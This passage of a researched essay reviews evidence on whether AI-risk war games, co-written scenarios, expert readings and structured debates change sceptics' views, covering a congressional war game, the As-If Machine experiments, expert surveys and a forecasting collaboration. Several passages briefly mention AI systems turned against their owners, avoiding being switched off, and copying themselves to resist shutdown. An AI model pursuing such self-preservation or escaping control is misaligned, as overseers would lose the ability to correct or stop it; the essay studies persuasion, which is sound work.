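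McCaul takes AI's capabilities seriously. Before reporters left the room, he told the participants how much destruction Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, could cause in the wrong hands, and that China was only three to five months behind. For someone with these beliefs, greater alarm about AI is a reason to build it faster. An organiser who measured only concern would count his reaction as a success, even if she had hoped to win support for slowing down.

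A game with a Chinese attacker obviously encourages this conclusion, but the same events could also support a more cautious one. A lawmaker who had just watched hackers turn an AI system against its owners might want strict tests before any railway or port relies on one. Another might want to talk to Beijing about keeping AI out of a confrontation over Taiwan. Some members may have made these arguments, but reporters had to leave so that everyone could speak freely, and the published conclusions are McCaul's.

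McCaul's broader conclusions may not have come from the game. He had described the small gap with China as a problem before it started, and the committee had already had several briefings from AI companies. In May, Anthropic had shown members how Mythos finds weaknesses in software. The lawmakers had also attended a demonstration of AI models without their usual safeguards. McCaul mentioned some more specific lessons after the game. He thought Taiwan was badly prepared for cyberattacks, wanted to explore including cyber weapons in foreign military sales, and wondered whether the Pentagon was making full use of AI agents that imitate a foreign power. These ideas are more closely connected to the exercise than his call for an American lead, but nobody recorded his views on them beforehand.

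In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee published a report urging the government to remove Chinese open-weight models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. They had opened the investigation in April, three months before the war game, so the report should not be presented as a result of the game.

### Exercises inside AI companies

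AI companies also rehearse crises, but outsiders know very little about how. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

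OpenAI confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson told Curi that its teams discuss a range of possible scenarios in preparedness exercises, and that the company does not regard these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The phrase "day after" in the headline does not mean that the companies use RAND's method. Curi does not report who takes part, how long the sessions last or whether any session has led a company to change a product or release.

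According to Curi, the planning is largely about how the public and politicians will react. The planners assume that Democrats will gain power in the midterm elections and quickly try to shut AI down, but will struggle because the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and because anyone can already download many capable models. An executive could prepare thoroughly for such a backlash without doing anything to make the catastrophe less likely.

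These exercises are also poor evidence of whether scenarios persuade sceptical developers. Curi writes that many leading AI researchers and executives already believe a major incident is inevitable, and many insiders told her they expect one within six to 12 months. Those beliefs may have prompted the exercises rather than resulted from them. Nobody has reported how a sceptical engineer reacted to an exercise.

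According to Curi, the companies are mainly hurrying to educate members of Congress. Executives do not expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a first disaster. Smith and colleagues also expect crises to drive American policy, so the companies may be right about the timing. A member of Congress who learned about AI crises mainly from the companies would be in much the same position as the European officials in the FlowGPT exercise, who had to rely on a developer's account of its own model.

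## Two experiments that compared co-writing a scenario with reading an expert's

None of the AI exercises described so far had a comparison group. In 2026, Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran two experiments with two comparison groups each. They randomly assigned some Americans to help write a scenario and others to read an expert's text on a related subject. Neither experiment was about AI risk, and the participants were members of the public, so the results can't show which activity would persuade our deputy director. But random assignment makes them better evidence about co-writing than anything from the AI exercises.

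### How the As-If Machine writes with a person

The As-If Machine is a web application built on a large language model. A user first fills in a form about her life. For the satellite experiment, the form asked where she lived, which service she relied on most in a normal day, and how much cash she would have if card readers stopped working. It also asked whom she would most want to reach if the phones failed, and what they would urgently need to sort out.

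Four AI agents, each with its own instructions, then use her answers. One writes an opening set in her circumstances, which she sees at the top of the page. Another predicts how the event would affect her, and a third turns the opening and the predictions into a plot, which she doesn't see. She continues the story in her own words. Whenever she pauses mid-sentence, the fourth agent suggests a few words that fit the hidden plot. She can press Tab to accept them or keep typing. Across both experiments, participants accepted about 17% of the suggestions.

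Early testers disliked it when the AI told them what they were feeling, so the researchers instructed it not to. In the experiments, the AI mostly added physical details and events, and the worry came from the participants.

The researchers kept control of the premise. Their instructions for the satellite story had the disruption last for days and end with "no fix, no rescue, no hopeful pivot". A participant could write a rescue anyway, but the suggestions would keep returning to the disruption. One participant in the other experiment complained that the AI stuck to the original problem when she wanted to solve it. In this respect, the As-If Machine is more like a role-play exercise than a workshop that starts with a blank page.

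### Three groups and two topics

The first experiment, in April 2026, was about science funding and had 1,007 participants. One group of 333 spent about six minutes co-writing a scenario with an AI. They imagined that they needed a medical specialist and that the first free appointment was 14 months away. The hospital's scheduler explained that the hospital had lost a federal training grant and now trained 40% fewer specialists. Another 331 people read an expert text about science. The remaining 343 used the same writing tool on an unrelated topic, either meeting a celebrity or living in a world where sounds turn into colours. Their answers show how people respond after a few enjoyable minutes of writing with an AI about something other than science funding.

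The second experiment, in August, was about protecting satellites from cyberattacks and had 894 participants. Of these, 298 spent seven minutes co-writing a story about an attack that cut off navigation, payments and communications, 303 read an expert text about such an attack, and 293 wrote about the celebrity or the colours.

Everyone answered questions straight afterwards. One question on psychological closeness was whether participants could imagine the effects on their own lives. The science experiment had only two questions on policy attitudes. The first was what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The second, how much American science had benefited the participant, is only loosely related to policy. The satellite experiment used seven sliders from 0 to 100, covering how important the issue was, how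 much the government should spend on it, and whether the participant would oppose politicians who cut that spending.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and set quotas to match the US population by age, sex and party. Participants needed at least 100 previous submissions and a 98% approval rating, so they were experienced with online studies.

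### Closer in both experiments, more supportive in one

The table shows how far the co-writers' average exceeded each comparison group's, in standard deviations (SD), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Topic and outcome | Compared with expert text | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
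| Satellite security: closeness | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

If the answers in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, an effect of 0.54 SD for satellites means the average co-writer is more supportive than about 71% of readers, where 50% would mean no difference. For science funding, an effect of 0.16 SD means she is more supportive than about 56%. The groups still overlap a lot. A randomly chosen co-writer would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader about 65% of the time for satellites and 55% for science funding. These percentages are approximate because answers on a scale with fixed ends can't be exactly normal.

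On the original scales, co-writers in the satellite experiment rated their intention to vote against a candidate who had cut the funding at 72 out of 100 on average, and readers rated theirs at 62. In the science experiment, co-writers wanted 19.4% of federal spending to go to the NIH, and readers wanted 17.2%. The standard deviation of the answers to that question, about 22 points, was larger than either average.

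Co-writing reliably made both issues feel closer, but its effect on policy attitudes was much less reliable. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned samples large enough to detect an effect of 0.23 SD. The effect for science funding was only 0.16 SD, with a confidence interval that starts almost at zero. People who imagined waiting 14 months for a doctor because of funding cuts supported science funding 0.10 SD more than people who did unrelated writing about meeting a celebrity, but this difference was not statistically significant.

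### The expert texts set a low bar

Subtracting one column from the other gives the effect of the expert texts compared with unrelated writing. Readers felt 0.44 SD closer to science funding and 0.52 SD closer to satellite security than people who had written about something else. But their policy attitudes were about 0.06 SD less favourable on science and only about 0.12 SD more favourable on satellites. With groups of around 300, neither policy difference is distinguishable from chance, so the two expert texts that co-writing outperformed may have had no effect on policy attitudes.

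The science text was an odd choice for comparison. It told the story of a girl whose cancer was cured by immunotherapy, so the readers learned about something science had already achieved for somebody else, while the co-writers imagined losing something in the future. Any difference between the groups could come from this contrast as easily as from the act of writing.

There was also reason to expect the text to fail. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science* (2021), Yotam Ophir and Kathleen Hall Jamieson randomly assigned 4,497 people to read different kinds of news story about science. None of the stories changed support for funding science. One was about an immunotherapy discovery for leukaemia, according to a summary by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which Jamieson directs. The Michigan researchers presumably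 used this story.

The satellite text was a better match, because it described how an attack would disrupt everyday life. Ashkinaze and colleagues call it a NATO workshop scenario titled *A Day Without Space*. Innovators Magazine lists a fictional scenario with the same title in a research competition run by NATO's Science and Technology Organization. In its flyer, NATO STO (2026) invited women aged 18 to 35 at universities to explain how their research could help with one of five such scenarios. If this is the same text, NATO wanted it to prompt research ideas and had no particular need to persuade readers to support higher spending.

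A longer and livelier scenario such as AI 2027 might have been harder for co-writing to beat than either expert text. The science experiment gives this slight support, because readers found the story of the girl more moving than co-writers found their own stories (4.6 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). In the satellite experiment, co-writers found their own stories more moving than readers found the expert's. Co-writing's advantage over the expert text differed between the two experiments, and the researchers estimate that this reversal could explain about a fifth of that difference.

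### Time, facts and control

The researchers report how long people wrote, but not how long the readers spent reading. Co-writers also filled in the form about their lives first. If readers finished in two or three minutes, part of the co-writers' advantage may come from having spent longer on the subject. The unrelated writing took as long as the co-writing, so time spent writing can't be the whole explanation, but time spent thinking about satellites could be.

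Co-writers may also have learned a fact that persuaded them. The instructions for the satellite story told the AI to make clear that satellites send out the timing signals that banks and power grids need. Many people don't know this, and finding out that your bank card depends on satellites is a good reason to care more about protecting them. When the researchers asked satellite co-writers what had worked, about 35% of the substantive answers described discovering this kind of everyday dependence or vulnerability. If learning this fact persuaded them, a one-page briefing that contained it might have worked nearly as well.

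It's also unclear whether personalisation or participation mattered more, since co-writers always got both. Neither experiment included a group who read a story written entirely by the AI about their own town, job and family. The distinction matters for workshops, which involve plenty of participation but less personalisation, because twelve officials writing one scenario about their ministry can't each make it about their own daily life.

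Workshop organisers put a lot of weight on ownership, but co-writers who felt more in control of their story were no more supportive of the policy (correlation 0.04) and felt only slightly closer to the issue (0.10). How much of the AI's text they had accepted made no difference. These are only correlations among people who all did the same task, and a workshop might create a much stronger sense of ownership than seven minutes with an autocomplete tool. Still, the managers in Borås who said they owned their recycling scenario may have been describing a pleasant feeling that has little to do with persuasion.

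The experiments don't test the older idea that people persuade themselves by inventing arguments, because the co-writers described what happened to them and never had to argue for anything. A workshop in which officials have to defend a policy would also require them to invent arguments, which could make it more persuasive.

Another possible problem is that the writing groups could lose participants in ways the reading group couldn't. The researchers excluded people whose writing tool broke down, and in the satellite experiment participants had to write a minimum amount before they could go on. People who hate writing may therefore have dropped out of the writing groups but stayed in the reading group. This is probably not a serious flaw. The remaining groups were similar on the measured traits. The people who wrote about celebrities and colours also had to meet the same conditions as the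 satellite co-writers, who outscored them by even more than they outscored the readers.

### People who already know the topic

Before the experiments, participants rated their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 7. The next table shows the advantage of co-writing over reading the expert's scenario, in standard deviations, for participants who chose 1 or 2 and for everyone else.

| Topic and outcome | Less familiar (1–2) | More familiar (3–7) |
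|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Satellite security: closeness | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | 0.68 | 0.47 |

All four effects were larger among people less familiar with the topic, though for satellites the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The clearest pattern, which appeared in both experiments, was that the gain in closeness over unrelated writing was smaller among people more familiar with the topic.

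The "more familiar" participants knew far less about AI than an engineer, who would circle 7. The average rating was just under 3, so many of them had probably only read the occasional article. Even so, co-writing had no detectable effect on their attitudes to science funding compared with the expert text (confidence interval −0.23 to 0.22 SD). This is bad news for anyone who hopes to persuade officials and developers.

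More familiar participants did change their views on satellites, though, so familiarity can't fully explain the difference. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people's attitudes to science funding were already more settled. They searched about eight million US news stories from the previous two years and found 493 that mentioned science funding but only 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. In the comparison groups, political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding and 0.7% for satellites. Participants in the science experiment were also about twice as likely to mention a view they already held.

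The researchers offer this explanation cautiously because they never varied how settled people's views were. They also changed the attitude questions between the experiments, and the two questions in the science experiment were poor. They checked whether the improved writing tool, differences between the samples, or answers already at the top of the scale could explain the gap, and found little sign of it.

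If they are right, the effect of co-writing depends a lot on whether AI risk is more like science funding or satellites. It may be more like satellites for a transport ministry official who has never thought about AI agents attacking a port. But AI developers know the subject well, and our deputy director works in a technology ministry and has heard the warnings many times, so for them it is surely more like science funding. For them, 0.16 SD, or even the zero among familiar participants, is a better guess than 0.54 at what co-writing would add.

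The experiments did not directly test co-writing's effect on sceptics, because the researchers asked people beforehand how familiar they were with the issue but not what they thought about it. Co-writing's effect on closeness seemed concentrated at the bottom of the scale, with fewer co-writers feeling that the issue had almost nothing to do with their lives. That is mildly encouraging, since many sceptics presumably start there. The researchers also found that co-writing worked about as well for people with unfavourable views of AI as for others. That is useful for getting reluctant people to use an AI writing tool, but someone can dislike chatbots and still think warnings of catastrophe are nonsense.

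The co-writers' criticisms are more informative about how a sceptic might react. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, which made up 29 of the 78 substantive criticisms, including one that the story was "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was among the details people most often praised and most often rejected. It helped some participants imagine the problem and gave others a specific claim to dispute, much as the year in the title did for AI 2027. Despite the complaints about plausibility, attitudes changed more in the satellite experiment, but its participants had little expertise to back up their doubts. An engineer who thinks a scenario is technically impossible can explain why to the rest of the group.

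### From a keyboard to a meeting room

A co-writer works alone with an AI for a few minutes, while an official in a workshop spends hours with colleagues and a facilitator, and her boss may be in the room. Discussion could make the effect larger, especially if someone she respects takes the scenario seriously, or smaller if the most senior person openly dismisses it.

People also imagine different things in the two activities. The As-If Machine makes a risk personal, which had drawbacks. About 13% of the criticisms in the science experiment were that participants focused on their own predicament and lost sight of science funding in general. In the satellite experiment, 17% said the story didn't explain how an attack caused the disruption or how policy could prevent it. An official has to think about a whole country and choose between measures, so a story about her own empty wallet may not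 help her much. Workshops that start from a decision should have less of this problem.

The results probably carry over best to AI risks that resemble a satellite attack. The criminals who use FlowGPT in RAND's European exercise would also shut down services that people rely on every day, and it is easy to imagine a shop where no card works. Most people find it much harder to imagine daily life under a superintelligence that pursues its own goals. A co-written story about that might not feel close, or might feel close but unbelievable.

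The experiments also measured only the early stages between attention and lasting change. The researchers recorded answers immediately after participants co-wrote or read a scenario and did not follow up, so the effect may have disappeared within a week. Participants could also indicate on a slider that they would vote against a politician without committing to do so.

The researchers also didn't check whether participants ended up with a more accurate view. They chose the disaster and steered the story towards a bad outcome, and the same tool would presumably work for an invented or exaggerated risk. Ashkinaze and colleagues raise this danger. They think it helps that people write their own stories and can refuse suggestions. They also told participants the general scenario in advance, but they acknowledge that someone else could skip that step.

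### How many workshops a trial would need

A trial with officials or developers would have to be a good deal larger than the workshops that organisers usually run. Suppose researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real, with the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

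where d is the true effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.3 SD, which lies between the two attitude effects of co-writing over the expert texts, this comes to about 175 people per group.

That figure assumes that all participants are independent, but people in the same workshop are not. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people in a workshop and r is the correlation between their answers. With 12 people per workshop and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, which raises the sample from 175 people to about 370, or 31 workshops.

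| True effect | People per group if answers are independent | People per group if answers correlate at 0.1 | Workshops of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 SD (as for satellites) | 54 | about 115 | 10 |
| 0.3 SD | 175 | about 370 | 31 |
| 0.16 SD (as for science funding) | 614 | about 1,290 | 108 |

The correlation is a guess, and the number of workshops needed is sensitive to it. If the correlation is 0.2, detecting an effect of 0.3 SD would require 47 workshops. The table also assumes that the readers discuss the text in groups of 12, which makes their answers correlated too. This design is better for testing whether writing adds anything to discussion, but it doubles the number of sessions. If the readers read alone, about 23 workshops and an equal number of readers would be enough.

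RAND's economic games and Intelligence Rising show that organisers can run programmes of roughly this size. Finding the right people would be harder. RAND's four games about rogue AI agents included only 17 current or former officials, while a trial with 31 workshops would need about 370 for the workshops and about another 370 to read a scenario.

Researchers could reduce these numbers by also asking everyone the same questions beforehand. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first set removes about half of the variation in the second (0.7² = 0.49), so the required sample also falls by about half if participants are independent. The earlier answers would also identify the sceptics, whose results the researchers could report separately if there were enough of them.

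A comparison of one workshop of 12 officials with 12 readers is easy to arrange but nearly useless as a test. Even if all the answers were independent, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect only if it were at least about 1.2 SD, more than twice the effect in the satellite experiment.

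## Sceptical AI researchers and forecasters who read or argued about the risk

Most people who used the As-If Machine knew little about their topics, and nobody seems to have tried it with AI specialists. But researchers have given specialists short texts about AI risk to read, and in one project they paid sceptics to argue about the risk for two months. None of these participants built a scenario, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether building one would help.

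### Four short readings for AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Each expert then received one of four extracts at random, which took under five minutes to read, and rated the statements again.

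One extract came from "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Field chose it as a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future, so it is the closest of the four to AI 2027. In another, Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI systems will not do what people want. In the third, Bill Joy warned mainly about other technologies. The fourth, a Wired article about blocking malicious uses of AI, was the baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

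After reading, the experts were slightly less inclined to call the risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say technical researchers should be concerned about them, but neither shift was statistically significant. Field describes the changes for each reading as minor and shows them only in a chart, without numbers. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the Wired article drew similar responses.

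The groups were too small to show much about the differences between the texts. Only 87 of the 111 experts got past the reading, or about 22 for each extract. With two groups of that size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.84 SD, or of about 0.6 SD if they adjust for earlier answers that correlate with the later ones at 0.7. Co-writing's advantage over the expert text on satellites was 0.54 SD. Field would probably have missed an advantage of that size for a scenario over the news article.

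The survey was better at detecting an overall change. Under the same assumption, the full sample of 87 experts would have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 0.23 SD, or just over a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The four readings together therefore probably did not shift these experts by much more than that on average.

Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. Experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, but the sample included doubters. Before the reading, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field doesn't report separately how much the doubters' views changed.

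77% also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of the experts must have thought the risks both overstated and worth their colleagues' concern. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a similar mixture of views. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that it was generally not the existential threat. Organisers should not assume that an AI developer who has other worries dismisses the existential threat.

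Some of Field's experts explained what they disliked about their extract. One objected to predicting tenfold improvements within a given number of years, and another pointed out that extending past trends in computer chips far enough would give impossibly small transistors. Both complaints seem to be about Aschenbrenner. A third reader saw no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Russell's extract got the best ratings for being plausible and convincing, which suggests that a calm argument from a respected colleague annoys experts less than a story does, though it does not show that the argument changed their minds more.

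Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research. For example, 63% of the experts knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Worried people may also be more likely to look up the research. If ignorance were the main obstacle, sceptics who studied the arguments closely should change their minds.

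### What machine-learning researchers like, and what moves them

In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns asked 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences, to rate several introductions to AI safety on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones, wanted more empirical evidence and disliked a focus on fear or existential risk.

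Their favourite was a series of blog posts by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. One reader of the results pointed out that the series hardly discusses AI risk until the last of its four posts, and that an article on an unrelated subject could have won. Another thought the authors should have asked how much each piece changed people's minds. Both objections are serious. A sceptic may like a text because it leaves out the claim she doubts, so an organiser who chose texts by their ratings could pick an inoffensive one that persuades nobody.

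Field attributes these preferences to interviews that Vael Gates conducted, but they come from the separate pilot survey. The interviews are more interesting as evidence of persuasion. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers one-to-one, asking what they thought of two standard arguments for AI risk. When Gates contacted them again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

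The second figure is one of very few about behaviour, and both figures are much more encouraging than Field's results. But the researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. "A lasting effect" need not mean greater concern, since a researcher might have found the arguments weaker than she expected. Most of the researchers were also fairly new to the subject: only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

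Unlike a text, an interviewer can answer the particular objection a sceptic raises. Thirty of the researchers said that AGI would never happen, but before the interview ended, nine of those thirty also estimated when it might. This may be one reason to expect more from a workshop than from a text, if someone in the room can answer technical objections. The interviews can't confirm this, because Gates didn't give the same arguments in writing to a similar group of researchers.

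### A tournament, then eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave sceptics far more time. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, estimated the chances of various disasters. Over 200 people took part, according to the institute's description, which is reproduced on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. They worked alone and in teams, and had incentives to write arguments that would persuade the others.

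The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly brought the two groups closer. Critics found this unsurprising, because participants had many other questions to answer and few of the experts knew much about machine learning. Perhaps the superforecasters had never heard the case for AI risk from someone who could make it well.

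*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" that the institute designed partly to test this explanation. In this kind of project, opponents work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

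The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics first read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that would help settle the dispute. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

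| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
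| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" meant only that humanity died out, or that its population or economy collapsed to a tiny fraction of today's and stayed there for a million years. The gap narrowed when the organisers asked about AI killing most people, but it was still very large.

The debate contributed even less to the slight convergence between the two groups than the medians suggest. Five sceptics raised their estimates because they had reconsidered, and four lowered theirs. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so on that measure they ended slightly less worried. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which would have happened without the debate.

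### Why 80 hours did not close the gap

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups reproduced their opponents' arguments fairly accurately. The sceptics could explain why AI systems might seek power and why companies might neglect safety, but still thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely. This counts against Field's explanation, at least for forecasters willing to study the subject for weeks. A few participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, so the groups may still have lacked a deeper understanding of each other's views.

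The participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer should reduce the difference between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

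Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 1% who finds a fairly good crux. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be alarming, which would move her to 3.37%, and otherwise she would move to 0.41%. The alarming answer would more than triple her estimate but still leave her far below the other group.

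The two groups agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most mental work this century. They disagreed about how long AI would take to become far more capable than people at everything, how often it would develop goals that endanger humanity, whether an advanced AI could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and evidence available by 2030 is unlikely to refute either.

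Some of the sceptics' objections apply directly to scenarios. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, accused the other side of "gaming out doom-loop scenarios based on theories" that would probably have little bearing on reality. Several others stressed that a story of extinction needs many separate steps, each of which could fail. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, one concerned participant mentioned the lack of a concrete story in which everybody dies. Another said that a story showing how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for estimating its probability. A scenario like AI 2027 would answer the first of these two objections but would still be open to the second.

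The sceptics generally doubted long chains of theoretical argument and were more interested in real demonstrations. They said they would take actual evidence of dangerous AI abilities seriously. People in both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. A workshop might persuade more sceptics by winning over one colleague they trust than by improving its scenario, but this is a guess based on what forecasters said about themselves.

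Many of the sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One regarded a 1% risk as high. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance. An organiser might gain nothing by trying to raise that sceptic's estimate, because the sceptic might already support the policy.

Forecasters' records so far do not show which side deserves more trust. The institute checked 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that level in 2025.

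### Taking part in a debate is different from writing a scenario

The collaboration involved far more participation than any workshop is likely to get from officials. Sceptics asked questions, wrote out their reasoning and chose much of the agenda, and they spent ten times as long on it as they would in a one-day workshop. Their estimates barely changed, which is the best evidence against the claim that sceptics change their minds once they are properly involved.

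Building a scenario might still have persuaded the sceptics. In Janis and King's experiments, people moved towards a view after improvising a speech in its favour. The sceptics here summarised the other side's case but never had to defend it or work out how events might lead from the present to a catastrophe. The organisers could have tested this by randomly assigning them to write or read such an account, though 11 sceptics are too few for a reliable answer.

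There was also no group that only read the essays, so the collaboration can't separate the effect of arguing from the effect of reading. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly and could explain why. Most of the sceptics had already defended a low estimate during the tournament, whereas an official who has never given a numerical estimate of AI risk has no such position to protect.

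Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that both theories had become more precise. The AI forecasters also ended up with a clearer idea of what they disagreed about. Rosenberg and colleagues later published the study of those forecasters in Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about the limits of the method.

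Field's survey has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It had random assignment and a baseline text, but its participants only read for a few minutes, so it doesn't measure the effect of taking part in a scenario. It also doesn't show whether a whole scenario, read with its supporting research, would do better than a short extract.

### A Harvard audience that was already worried

An event can seem much more persuasive when its audience already agrees with most of the message. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard based on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by audience questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares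 (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event.

After the talk, the average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The survey only compared answers before and after the talk, and the man who gave the talk helped write the paper. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who were unimpressed by the talk were less likely to answer the second survey, the true rise was smaller.

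The audience's views before the talk matter more for our question. Their estimate of the risk was about ten times the median of 5% that AI specialists gave when asked a similar question in 2023. The Harvard audience answered on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates but can hardly explain so large a difference. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend a talk on why AI will kill everyone are a poor stand-in for sceptical government officials.

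Familiarity with the arguments mattered here too. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about them, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten is too few to show that experts react against such talks, but the pattern resembles the science-funding experiment, where co-writing had the most effect on people who knew least.

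### Victims, dates and a real attack

Experiments with the public are easier to run but provide weaker evidence about officials and developers. In one experiment, 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Some stories followed a single victim and others gave statistics. All of them increased concern, but those about a victim increased it significantly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was an invented one about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed.

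This helps an author who wants to make people worry, but it gives less guidance on AI catastrophes, which have no victims yet and would have too many to follow individually. The researchers also measured readers' concern but did not judge whether readers ought to be more concerned.

Giving the danger an earlier date seems to have less effect. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI capable of replacing many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates hardly affected people's policy preferences or when they expected jobs to disappear. Only the 2060 date significantly increased their worry about losing work, perhaps because they found it more believable. The survey was about jobs, and people may react differently to a date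 for a catastrophe. Still, the year in its title may have drawn attention to AI 2027 without making readers much more likely to believe it.

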